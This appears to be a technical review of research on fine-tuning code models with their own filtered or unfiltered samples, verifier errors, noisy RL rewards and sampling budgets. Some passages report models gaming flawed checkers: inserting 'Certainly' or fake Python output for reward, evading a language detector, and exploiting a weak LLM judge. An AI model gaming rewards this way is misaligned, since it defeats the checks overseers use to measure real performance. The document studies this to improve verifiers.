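The body of the function could start in several good ways. The token "lo" leads to a binary search, "for" to a scan through the whole list, and "return" to a one-line answer. The team calls such a position a fork. After "items[" in the fifth line, only "mid" makes sense, and they call that a lock. A model usually gets a lock right, but it leaves a little probability on many wrong tokens, so the chance of at least one error grows over a program. If a model gets each of 50 locks right 98 percent of the time, it gets all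 of them right 36 percent of the time.

Low temperatures are better for locks, and high temperatures are better for forks. In the example below, the lock has one right token with a probability of 98 percent and ten wrong ones with 0.2 percent each. The fork has four good tokens, with probabilities of 40, 30, 15 and 10 percent, and ten wrong ones with 0.5 percent each. The last column adds a top-p of 0.8.

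| | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.6 | Temperature 1.6, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: right token | 98% | over 99.9% | 83% | 100% |
| Fork: likeliest good token | 40% | 57% | 29% | 36% |
| Fork: least likely good token | 10% | 4% | 12% | 15% |
| Fork: all wrong tokens | 5% | 0.1% | 19% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes errors unlikely at the lock but nearly rules out the fourth option at the fork. Raising it makes that option slightly more likely, but wrong tokens become much more common at both positions. With truncation, only the right token remains at the lock, while all four good tokens remain at the fork with more equal probabilities. SSD trains the model toward the distributions in this last column.

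The loss shows why the two positions change differently. Let S be the set of tokens that survive truncation, q(v) the share of the samples that use token v, and K the total probability that the model in training gives to S. The average loss at that position is

loss = −log K − Σ_{v in S} q(v) log (p(v) / K)

The first term falls as probability moves from the discarded tokens to the surviving ones. The second term depends only on how the model divides probability among the surviving tokens. At a lock with one surviving token, the second term is zero, so training only removes the wrong tokens. At a fork, training also makes the surviving tokens' probabilities more equal if the sampling temperature was above 1.

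### Is training necessary?

Sampling from the original model with the same settings would also produce the last column of the example. But training lets the decoder apply a second temperature and truncation. Because the locks are already safe, the second temperature can be higher, which makes the less common options at forks more likely.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no single setting of temperature, top-k and top-p can treat forks and locks this differently. But if the model learned its training distribution perfectly, a decoder could get the same result from the original model by applying both sets of settings in turn at every token. The team reports no test of such a decoder, so their results show that SSD beats ordinary temperature tuning, but not that it beats every way of decoding the original model.

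They calculated the effect exactly in a toy model with 16 tokens, where success requires getting through a fork and three locks. The original model's best success rate is 8.3 percent, at a temperature of 0.64. After SSD, the best rate is 13.8 percent, at a temperature of 2.09. Only one token at the fork leads to success, and the original model doesn't rank it first. The toy model therefore shows the value of giving a lower-ranked token a chance of being sampled, rather than of keeping several good choices.

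Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit the explanation. In the original model, truncation usually left only about one token, even at higher temperatures, which would explain why changing the temperature had so little effect. After SSD, it often left several. The team didn't check whether those extra tokens led to correct programs.

### How the two temperatures combine

Dividing the scores by one temperature and then by another is the same as dividing them by the product. Without truncation, a model that perfectly learned samples from temperature T_train should therefore behave, at temperature T_eval, like the original at

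T_eff = T_train × T_eval

For example, training at temperature 1.5 and testing at 0.8 should be like using the original model at 1.2, the product of the two temperatures. In shorter training runs without truncation, this product explained about three quarters of the variation in Qwen3-30B-Instruct's scores, and the best value was around 1.2. Truncation made the relation less exact but raised the scores. The best of all the shorter runs scored 49.7 percent, with a training temperature of 2, a top-k of 10 and a test temperature of 1.1.

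The relation may help explain a less favorable result from another team. *SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for five rounds on its own unchecked solutions to MBPP exercises. With ordinary sampling at temperature 0.8, pass@1 rose from 37.9 to 41.3 percent. With settings adapted from SSD, including a temperature of 1.5, pass@1 was nearly unchanged at 37.8 percent after one round and fell to 36.0 after five.

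Long and colleagues tested both models at temperature 0.8. Without truncation, the products after the first round would be 0.64 and 1.2, and a low value usually favors pass@1. The average number of different correct programs among 16 samples fell from 4.0 to 3.1 with ordinary sampling and to 3.7 with the SSD settings. The model and the training problems were much smaller than in the Apple experiments, and Long and colleagues say they weren't trying to reproduce those results. Still, the high-temperature recipe may not work for every model without further tuning.

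### Training on mostly broken programs

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the method fail by sampling from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 without truncation and keeping every output. About 62 percent of the outputs contained no usable code block, and many that began as sensible Python turned into a jumble of languages partway through. The final training loss was 11.29. Guessing evenly among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.9, so much of the training text was close to random.

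The fine-tuned model still scored 48.1 percent, against 42.4 for the original, and its pass@5 rose from 53.5 to 64.0 percent. These are the best results from 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, so they are probably a little too high, but 62 of the combinations beat the original. The gains depended on truncation and a moderate temperature at test time. At a temperature of 1.3, the model did worse than the original.

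The formula for combining temperatures doesn't explain this result well. The best test temperature was 0.9, so the fine-tuned model should have behaved like the original at 1.8. If it had, the original could have scored 48.1 percent without training, but its best score in the temperature tests was 43.5 percent. Either the model learned only part of what was in the samples, or those tests missed a good combination of temperature and truncation.

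### What SSD says about filtering

The run with broken programs makes it unlikely that most of the gain comes from imitating correct solutions. But Zhang and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model only with its original, not with a model trained only on correct samples. Their results show that a model can improve without a filter, but not whether a filter would have improved it more. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many of the standard training samples were correct.

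A fair comparison would use the same problems in both training sets, with a correct sample for each problem in one set and a random sample in the other. Otherwise, the filter would also make the training set smaller and easier.

In the 2022 puzzle experiments, by contrast, a model learned much more from checked solutions than from unchecked ones. This may be because the solutions came from a different model, Codex, whose mistakes may have been new to the model being trained.

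### Self-Verified Distillation: the model checks its own samples

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, did compare filtered and unfiltered samples. Their filter doesn't run any code. The model that wrote a solution also checks it in three ways:

- It guesses the question from the solution alone, then compares its guess with the real question.
- It looks for factual and logical errors.
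- It judges whether the solution is complete and correct.

In the strictest version, the model runs each of the three checks five times, and a solution has to pass all 15 runs. If a correct solution passes each run 98 percent of the time and a wrong one 80 percent, running each check once would let through 94 percent of correct solutions and 51 percent of wrong ones. With five repeats, those shares would fall to 74 and 4 percent. More wrong solutions would pass if the model tended to miss the same mistake every time.

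Lee and Liang started from 9,168 coding questions and normally kept the first accepted solution to each. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen3-4B on two versions of LiveCodeBench.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| One sample per question, each check once | 46.4% | 39.4% |
| One sample, each check three times | 49.3% | 41.4% |
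| One sample, each check five times | 48.9% | 41.6% |
| Eight samples, each check once | 46.2% | 39.2% |
| Eight samples, each check three times | 45.5% | 44.2% |
| Eight samples, each check five times | 49.0% | 41.9% |

Unfiltered training made the model slightly worse, while the strictest filter with eight samples raised its score by an average of 4.2 points across two benchmarks. (The abstract's figure of 8.3 is the sum of the two gains.) The scores are noisy. With eight samples, going from three repeats to five raised one score by 3.5 points and lowered the other by 2.3. But training on eight of the nine filtered sets Lee and Liang tried gave higher scores on both benchmarks than training on the unfiltered set.

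This doesn't contradict the Apple results, because the unfiltered samples used temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95 rather than the SSD recipe. Long and colleagues used the same two settings for their ordinary samples and saw a small gain, so the effect of unchecked training also seems to depend on the model and the task. The amount of training also differed. Lee and Liang trained for 4,000 steps with 64 solutions per step. If the unfiltered set had one solution per question, the full run went through it about 28 times, so the model could have memorized wrong solutions.

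Their experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from correctness. They don't report how many accepted programs were correct or how many questions each filter removed. The checks may have favored clear solutions or particular kinds of question. Zhou and colleagues tested the role of correctness more directly by changing a filter's precision.

Unfiltered training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 59.3 to 62.3 percent on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 50.8 to 56.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The strictest filter with eight samples raised these scores further, to 69.3 and 60.4 percent.

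Lee and Liang also used the same checks to choose answers at test time, without training. On the AIME problems, this raised the original Qwen3-4B to 68.0 percent, slightly below the fine-tuned model's 69.3. This method took up to 168 model calls per problem, eight to write solutions and 160 to check them, while the fine-tuned model needed one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, checking at test time scored higher than fine-tuning on AIME, 67.7 percent compared with 64.7, but slightly lower on another mathematics contest.

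## How errors in the filter change what the model learns

With a stricter filter, usually fewer programs are accepted, they solve easier problems, and a larger share of them are correct. In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues separated these effects by changing the filter while keeping the number of training programs the same.

The researchers started with the lightly trained Qwen3-4B that solved 20.4 percent of new APPS problems on the first try. They used its samples to build three training sets of 1,300 programs each. Programs in the first set passed every test, those in the second passed at least half of the tests but not all, and those in the third had valid syntax but failed at least one test. The researchers trained the model on each set, alongside the same original solutions, with eight random seeds, and tested it on 470 held-out problems.

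| Programs in the training set | Solved with one sample | Coverage with eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Passed every test | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Passed at least half, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
| Valid syntax, but failed a test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

Training on programs that only had valid syntax left the single-sample score unchanged and lowered coverage by about three points. Training on the half-passing programs raised the single-sample score by 2.1 points, even though none was a verified solution. Many of them presumably contained most of a correct program.

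The three sets didn't cover the same problems, so the team also trained on only the 173 problems that appeared in all three. The model trained on programs that passed every test still scored 3.3 points higher than the one trained on programs that passed half of them.

In practice, a lenient filter would accept fully correct programs along with half-correct ones. When the team built a set containing both, the strict filter's lead shrank to 1.0 point.

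### Measuring the value of precision

Next, the team varied precision directly by building a new set of 1,300 passing programs and replacing some of them with failing programs for the same problems. Each result is an average over 23 training seeds. The last column shows what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to precision.

| Precision | Gain in points | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|
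| 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.875 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The fit is very close, and it also held on 320 test problems that the team added only after settling the analysis on the first 150.

The algebra of the training loss suggests why the relation is a straight line. Let P be the model's chance of passing a problem and π the precision of the training programs for it. If those programs are random draws from the model's own successes and failures, the expected first update is

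(π − P) / (1 − P)

times the update from correct programs alone. Failing programs push the model in exactly the opposite direction from passing ones, because making failure more likely makes success less likely. With P = 0.2, a precision of 0.6 gives half of the full update. A precision of 0.2 gives none, since the training set is then no better than unfiltered samples.

By this formula, the gain should reach zero at a precision of P, but the measured line reaches zero at a precision of about zero, possibly because every run also trained on the original solutions again, which may have added some gain. That would also explain why training on 1,300 failing programs left the single-sample score unchanged instead of lowering it.

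Precision isn't the only factor that affects the gain. Training on the clean set in this experiment raised the score by 7.4 points, while training on the strict filter's output in the first experiment raised it by only 5.2, with as many passing programs. Zhou and colleagues built the clean set separately and fixed how many programs came from each problem. They don't explain the gap, but the choice of problems is a likely cause. The gap is slightly larger than the loss from making a quarter of the programs wrong.

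"Correct" here also means only that a program passed the APPS tests. Those tests accept some wrong programs, so the true precision of the clean set was probably below 1.

### Accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones

A filter can also reject correct programs. To compare the two errors, Zhou and colleagues drew 48 samples per problem and built six training sets of 944 programs, each with the same number of programs from every problem. The table compares the error-free set with each of the other five.

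| Error | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Filter rejects a quarter of the correct programs | −0.15 |
| Filter rejects half of the correct programs | +0.16 |
| Filter rejects three quarters of the correct programs | −0.03 |
| A mixture, half of each error | −0.87 |
| A quarter of the training programs are wrong | −1.58 |

False negatives did not measurably harm the model, even when the filter rejected most of the correct programs. The mixture of both errors did about half as much harm as the full amount of false positives, as expected if only false positives matter.

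Suppose 12 of a problem's 48 samples are correct and the training set has room for two samples from that problem. A filter that rejects nine of the 12 still leaves three correct samples, which are probably about as useful as the ones it rejected. But a false positive takes one of the two places and trains the model to write a wrong program.

This works only if enough correct programs remain. If just two of the 48 samples were correct and the filter rejected each with 75 percent probability, it would reject both more than half of the time, and the problem would drop out of the training data. The experiment was designed to avoid such losses, but real tests often cause them, because a single illegal input can make every correct program for a problem fail. Low recall also increases the compute needed, since a filter that rejects three quarters of correct programs requires about four times as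 many samples to collect the same number.

Replacing correct programs with wrong ones also leaves fewer correct ones, which could account for part of the loss. To test this, the team took the 708 correct programs from the set in which a quarter were false positives and trained on them in three ways. Compared with training on the error-free set of 944, training on the 708 alone gave a score 0.9 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Repeating 236 of them to bring the total back to 944 gave a score 0.4 points higher, which could also be chance. Adding the 236 wrong programs instead gave a score 2.2 points lower, so having fewer correct programs does not explain the whole loss.

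### Stricter filters and more samples

Drawing more samples could make up for a weak filter. Zhou and colleagues tested this by building four training sets of 900 programs each, one for each combination of two filters and two sample budgets. The table shows scores on 150 problems, in points above the score for the weaker filter with eight samples.

| Filter | 8 samples per problem | 32 samples per problem |
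|---|---|---|
| At least half of the tests, but not all | 0 | +0.3 |
| All tests | +2.1 | +3.7 |

Increasing the samples from eight to 32 added 1.6 points with the strict filter and produced no measurable gain with the weaker one. The strict filter with eight samples scored 1.8 points higher than the weaker filter with 32. Both filters need only one run of the tests per program.

The extra samples helped because the model solved more problems. The number of programs doesn't explain the gain, because the training sets were the same size.

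The weaker filter in this comparison excludes fully correct programs, so it is worse than any filter people would use. Extra samples would probably help more if the filter also accepted those programs.

A second round of strict filtering added a further 2.6 points, and the number of training problems with a passing program rose from 527 to 660.

### Games that launch

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a very different task. In GameCraft-Bench, a model turns a one-paragraph description into a complete project for the Godot game engine. One broken script or missing file can stop the whole game from running. The filter starts each project in the engine and accepts it only if it loads without errors.

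The team trained Qwen3-14B on 111 finished projects and tested it on 25 tasks from kinds of game that weren't in the training data. In each round, the latest model wrote eight projects per training task. The team kept up to two that launched, added them to the training data and fine-tuned the base model again.

| Stage | New training projects | Projects that launch | Coverage with 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
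| Before the first round | – | 8.8% | 84% |
| After round 1 | 67 | 13.6% | 88% |
| After round 2 | 123 | 30.9% | 100% |
| After round 3 | 186 | 42.2% | 100% |

For comparison, the team repeated the first round with a lenient filter that opens a project and quits, ignoring most errors. It accepted 887 of the model's 888 projects, though only 73 launched cleanly. Training on 67 projects chosen this way, 54 of them broken, gave a launch rate of 8.6 percent, no better than before. Adding 67 copies of the original projects lowered the rate to 5.6 percent.

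Another comparison shows that projects that pass the same filter can differ in how useful they are for training. When the team trained on 67 launching projects from a later model, the launch rate after training was 22.4 percent, compared with 13.6 percent when the projects came from the first model.

A project can also launch without following its description. A separate AI judge found that the number of projects that did both rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 over the three rounds. The launch rate grew faster, so the share of launching projects that followed their description fell from roughly 57 to 34 percent. The filter didn't check the description, so it couldn't select for projects that followed it.

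Most of the gain seems to come from producing working projects more often, rather than from solving tasks the starting model could not solve. On four tasks, none of the starting model's 32 samples per task produced a project that launched, but between 3 and 23 did when it was given 512 samples per task. With 32 samples per task, the model from round 3 produced between 6 and 25 projects that launched.

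### The same errors in reinforcement learning

Filtered fine-tuning leaves a rejected program out of the training data, while reinforcement learning with a baseline makes the model less likely to write it again. Suppose all eight samples for a problem are correct, so that under reinforcement learning accurate tests would give the model nothing to learn. If the tests wrongly reject each program independently with a probability of 25 percent, at least one correct program fails 90 percent of the time, and training pushes the model away from it.

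Zhou and colleagues tested both errors with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each sample's reward with the average for the same problem. They trained with eight random seeds on 50 problems that the model initially solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. The last column shows the average reward that accurate tests would have given the model's samples during training.

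| Error in the rewards | Groups of samples with equal rewards | Accurate reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 0.696 |
| Accepts a quarter of wrong programs | 36.7% | 0.629 |
| Rejects a quarter of correct programs | 14.1% | 0.608 |

False negatives gave the model more to learn from, but much of it was misleading. On new problems, models trained with false negatives scored 1.9 points lower than those trained with false positives, with a 95 percent interval from 5.1 points lower to 1.0 higher. This reverses the order in filtered fine-tuning, where false positives did more harm, but the difference is small compared with the variation between seeds, so the reversal is plausible but not established.

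A theory of noisy rewards from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, helps explain why the order might change. They let p be the model's chance of writing a wrong program and derive how it changes during GRPO training:

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the share of correct programs that the tests accept minus the share of wrong programs that they accept. If J is positive, p falls toward zero and errors affect only how fast it falls, but if J is negative, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with random errors in the rewards.

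J was 0.75 for both kinds of error in the GRPO experiment, but the speed of learning also depends on σ. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, σ is 0.50 with the false negatives and 0.42 with the false positives, so by this formula the model learns about 20 percent faster with the false positives. If it is right only 20 percent of the time, σ is 0.36 with the false negatives and 0.49 with the false positives, and it learns about 37 percent faster with the false negatives. Which error is worse may therefore depend on how hard the problems are.

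### Random errors in the rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error reinforcement learning can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B on the short Python exercises of MBPP. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse all the test results for that group of samples. The scores below are the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, late in training.

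| Chance of reversal | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 88.4% |
| 20% | 88.4% |
| 30% | 87.0% |
| 40% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 35.5% |

With a 20 percent chance of reversal, the score fell by less than a point, although the 95 percent interval allows for a loss of up to 2.9. The errors partly cancel over many updates. If p is now the chance of reversal, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2p times its normal size, or 60 percent at p = 0.2.

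Errors do not cancel this way in filtered fine-tuning. Suppose a model solves a problem 20 percent of the time and each test result has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong. Out of 100 samples, the filter accepts on average 16 correct programs and 16 wrong ones, a precision of 50 percent. At the rate Zhou and colleagues measured, half of the gain would be lost.

Plesner and colleagues recommend precision over recall in their abstract, but their experiments don't support preferring either one. They explain that swapping the false positive and false negative rates in their setup leaves the training signal essentially unchanged.

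They also replaced the tests with language models that judged whether a program would pass. The best score was 87.1 percent with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 percent with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0 percent with real tests. With the smaller judge, the model's reward kept rising while its real score fell. This is consistent with the model learning to write programs that the judge wrongly accepts, though they did only one training run with each judge.

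### Errors that a model can learn

Random errors give a model no consistent pattern to learn, but if tests always accept the same kind of wrong answer, the model may learn to produce it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic errors like this on addition and subtraction problems, where every answer can be checked exactly. With an accurate checker, its models improved from about 20 percent correct to about 90 percent.

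Consistent false negatives mostly slowed training. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the two models learned to avoid that format. When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to produce answers that the language detector misclassified.

Consistent false positives did lasting damage. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models soon earned full reward whether or not the answer was right, so they stopped improving early. Accepting any answer with the word "python" was much worse. The models started writing Python code and inventing its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

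The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict how much damage its errors did. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting only those on one side produced fewer false positives but worse results, probably because it pushed the models to guess consistently too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues found that when the checker rewarded certain wording, the initial error rate mattered less than how often the model already used that wording and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average.

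Using an accurate checker in one of every ten steps mostly fixed the cases where progress had stalled, but preventing a collapse required one in every second step.

Arithmetic with a planted error differs greatly from code with ordinary weak tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the weak tests that MBPP already has. He trained small models on the same 250 problems with either the original tests (about three per problem) or a separate set (about 105 per problem). The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which he trained with five seeds for 400 steps.

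The original tests gave the model 8.4 points more reward during training than the larger set did. On new problems, training with the larger set raised the score by only 0.2 points, and the upper limit of Zhang's estimate was 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set didn't grow during training. The untrained models had already written many of the same wrong outputs, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without producing new ones.

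That fits the arithmetic results if the mistakes are specific to individual problems. Writing "Certainly" works on every problem, but missing a particular edge case works only on problems whose tests don't cover it. Both versions also improved by only two to three points on new MBPP problems, so there was little gain to lose, though a true gap of 0.75 points would still be a sizable part of it.

*HARDTESTGEN* found a larger effect on contest problems. It trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, using either its own tests or those from TACO, an older dataset.

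| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with *HARDTESTGEN* tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The better tests accept fewer wrong programs and reject fewer correct ones, so the result doesn't show which improvement mattered. The benchmark has only 105 problems, and the difference in pass@1 amounts to between two and three problems. The pass@10 difference of about eight problems is more convincing.

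### Why filtering helped in some experiments and not in others

The evidence that precision matters so much for filtered fine-tuning comes mostly from one research group. Zhou and colleagues used only one 4-billion-parameter model and introductory problems in their coding experiments. Their training examples had at most 1,536 tokens, too few for the long reasoning traces that stronger models learn from.

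*HARDTESTGEN* includes a small independent experiment that compares training on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. The team sampled five solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B and chose 4,989 problems with at least one passing and one failing solution. From these, they built three training sets, each with one solution per problem.

| Solutions in the training set | pass@1 | pass@10 |
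|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Incorrect | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Correct | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Training on correct solutions gave the best result of the three, but pass@1 was still lower than the untrained model's. A filter can therefore select better training data without making the training worthwhile. The scores come from the same 105 problems, so the gaps in pass@1 amount to only a few problems.

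The experiments that seem to disagree about filtering held different things fixed.

| Comparison | Same number of examples | Same problems | Better training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and unchecked Codex puzzles | Yes | No | Checked |
| Ahmad and colleagues, passing and all solutions | No | No | All |
| Ahmad and colleagues, passing and failing solutions | Yes | No | Failing |
| Gureja and colleagues, one of each per problem | Yes | Yes | Correct |
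| *HARDTESTGEN*, one of each per problem | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Zhou and colleagues, precision from 0.25 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Correct |

Training on correct solutions worked better in all three experiments that kept the problems and the number of examples the same. The results differ only when the filter also changes which problems are included.

The results differ most when the only change is adding wrong programs to a set of correct ones. In an experiment on APPS, Zhou and colleagues added 236 wrong programs to 708 correct ones, and the score fell by about 1.3 points. In the OpenCodeReasoning experiment, the score rose after adding nearly twice as many failing solutions as there were passing ones. But the wrong APPS programs covered no new problems and came without long reasoning, whereas the failing OpenCodeReasoning solutions added hard problems and a stronger model's reasoning.

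A filter helps when the benefit of higher precision outweighs the harm of losing problems. Zhou and colleagues kept the problems fixed, so their straight line shows only the effect of precision. For hard problems with no passing solution, nobody has measured when training on a strong model's failed attempt becomes worse than leaving the problem out.

Apple's self-distillation experiments don't fit in the table because they had no filtered set for comparison. Zhou and colleagues saw no gain like Apple's when they trained on failing APPS programs, but they didn't use Apple's sampling settings or train on a random, unfiltered sample.

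## What a larger sample budget buys

A sample takes about the same compute whether it goes into a training set or answers a new problem, but a team generates a training set once and test-time samples for every problem. In both cases, the chance of at least one success in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance for a single sample. If p is 0.01, the chance is 8 percent with 8 samples and 47 percent with 64. Another 64 samples raise it to 72 percent, about half the gain from the first 64.

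### The price of one passing program

Getting one accepted program takes 1/yield samples on average. The table shows the cost of collecting one program for each of four problems.

| Yield | Samples per accepted program | Share of all samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |

The hardest problem takes 90 percent of the sample budget. Many problems use a lot of samples without producing a solution. When Zhou and colleagues sampled programs for APPS problems, 65 percent of the samples went to problems that the model never solved.

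The number of samples needed per accepted program can also be misleading. In the earlier example of a problem with a success rate of 0.1 percent, one in 167 samples passed the tests, but most of those were wrong, and it still took 1,000 samples on average to get a correct program.

### Spending more on hard problems

The simplest plan gives every problem the same number of samples. A team can instead stop sampling a problem once a program passes, and use the remaining samples on the others. Suppose three problems have success rates of 50, 5 and 0.5 percent, and the team has a budget of 192 samples.

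| Success rate | Chance of a passing program with 64 samples each | Chance if sampling stops at the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 27% | about 57% |

The first two problems together need about 22 samples on average, which leaves about 170 for the third. The team gets only one program for each of the easier problems, instead of about 32 and 3.

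*NExT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-L to repair faulty Python programs, using only the harder problems. The model receives the program and a record of its variables as it runs, then writes an explanation and a fix. Unit tests select the fixes that work. Before the first round, the team measured the base model's score on each training task and kept only those below a threshold.

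The team reports that this greatly reduced the compute needed for sampling and made the final model better at repairs. The share of programs repaired rose by 26.1 percentage points on one benchmark and 14.3 on another, though these gains come from the whole method. Skipping easy problems lowers the total number of samples but raises the number needed for each accepted program, so it makes sense only if more programs from easy problems would have taught the model little. Gureja and colleagues found a six-point advantage for a harder mix of problems, which suggests this is often true. Ficek and colleagues took a milder approach, keeping the easy problems but drawing more solutions for the hard ones.

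The few programs that pass on hard problems may also be poor examples. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) reports that these programs are often brute-force solutions, which run slowly. A model trained on them learns to write slow code, and many of its programs would exceed the time limit in a contest.

### How many solutions to keep

When several programs pass, the team must choose how many to train on. *GiFT* (2025), which uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a baseline, draws 60 programs per problem at temperature 1 and trains on eight, repeating some if fewer than eight are available.

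Keeping several solutions was already common in mathematics. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes collecting varied reasoning paths as the core of such methods. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that researchers kept the paths different from one another by using edit distance, which counts the small changes needed to turn one text into another.

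A later mathematics experiment suggests why one solution per problem may not be enough. *CoScale-RL* (2026) used 90 problems in combinatorics and probability, with ten correct solutions to each from a stronger model. The team fine-tuned separate models on one to ten solutions per problem, then tested whether each model could solve the same problems at least once in 16 tries. Some problems needed more solutions than others before a model could solve them, even after 12 passes through the data. The solutions were about 10,000 tokens long, which made them hard to memorize.

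Gureja and colleagues ran a similar test on code. They kept the problems fixed and trained on one, two or five solutions per problem, drawn from several models. Both two and five solutions gave a higher average score than one. But the selected solutions passed only half of their tests on average, and the extra solutions also made the training set larger, so the result doesn't show whether variety helped or the model just benefited from more training.

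When the number of examples is fixed, new problems seem to be worth more than extra solutions, as in the X-Coder experiments.

### Near-duplicates and temperature

Extra solutions add little if they are all alike. Suppose a model can solve a problem in five ways, and uses one of them in 80 percent of its correct programs and each of the others in 5 percent. Ten accepted programs then contain 2.6 different methods on average, and 40 contain 4.5. If the team trains on a random handful of these programs, most will use the same method. Removing near-duplicates before choosing them gives the rarer methods more weight.

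Near-duplicates are hard to recognize in code. Edit distance, like BLEU, compares the text of programs rather than their methods. Running the programs doesn't help much either, because correct programs usually print the same output.

Raising the temperature makes samples more varied but usually lowers the yield. It can still reduce the number of samples needed to collect a given variety of methods. In the example, if 20 percent of samples pass, 40 accepted programs take 200 samples. Suppose a higher temperature halves the yield but makes all five methods equally common. Then half as many samples, 100, give ten accepted programs, which contain 4.5 different methods on average, the same as the 40.

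### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Suppose a team draws 64 samples for each of 1,500 problems, or 96,000 in all. Fine-tuning on the programs that pass raises the model's chance of solving a new problem from 0.05 to 0.10 per sample. To solve a problem with at least 90 percent probability, the model needs

k ≥ log 0.1 / log (1 − p)

samples. That is 45 samples before fine-tuning and 22 after, a saving of 23 per problem. The 96,000 training samples have therefore paid for themselves after about 4,200 new problems.

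This calculation leaves out the computation used for training. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it. Three passes through 5,000 accepted programs would then take about as much computation as generating 45,000 samples, which moves the break-even point to about 6,100 problems.

Running the tests also takes compute. If every program goes through the same tests in training and in use, this adds the same amount of compute to each sample, and the break-even point doesn't change. The break-even point comes later if the training tests are slower than those used afterward.

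The saving is also smaller if the system can test each program as it goes and stop at the first success. The original model then needs 20 samples on average and the fine-tuned one needs 10, a saving of only 10 per problem. The break-even point rises to 9,600 problems, not counting the training cost.

The calculation also assumes that all problems are equally hard. An average success rate of 0.05 could instead mean that the model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the rest, so extra samples would not help. Real problem sets fall between these extremes, which is why AlphaCode gained only a few points from each tenfold increase in samples. Fine-tuning that helps mostly with easy problems can double the average success rate but save few samples on the hard problems, which use the most samples.

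### Choosing which programs to test

A system can sometimes find a correct program more efficiently by testing only some of its samples. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies systems that first score each program with a reward model, whose scores take little compute but are unreliable. The system then decides whether to run a proper check, such as the hidden tests, and stops when a program passes.

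Let a be the cost of drawing and scoring one program, b the cost of checking it, and h the chance that a program with a given score passes. If the system knew h for every score, the best policy would be to check a program only when h is above a threshold τ, which satisfies

b × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = a × τ

Here E is the average over the programs that the model writes. The expected cost of finding a correct program is b/τ.

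Suppose drawing a program takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. One program in ten gets a high score. Half of the high-scoring programs are correct, compared with 1 percent of the rest. A program is then worth checking only if its probability of being correct is above 0.25, so the system checks only the high-scoring programs and uses 40 units on average to find a correct one. Checking every program would take about 186.

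If a check takes only 0.1 units, the threshold falls to about 0.005, and the system should check every program. This is probably the more common case for contest problems, where tests often take a fraction of a second and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per program. Careful selection matters more when tests are slow or submissions are limited.

In practice, h is unknown. The team's algorithm, ADAP, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. It works in stages with growing budgets. In each stage it draws new programs, ranks all the unchecked ones by score, and checks those at the top. Easy problems usually end in an early stage, so they take little compute.

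The paper proves that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the best possible, which is a very loose guarantee. The results on LiveCodeBench are more encouraging. ADAP's average cost there was 5.5 times lower than that of the cheapest policy with fixed numbers of samples and checks that always solved the problem. With the same average budget, the best fixed policy succeeded in 88 percent of trials. Choosing the best numbers of samples and checks for each problem in hindsight would have cost about a quarter as much as ADAP.

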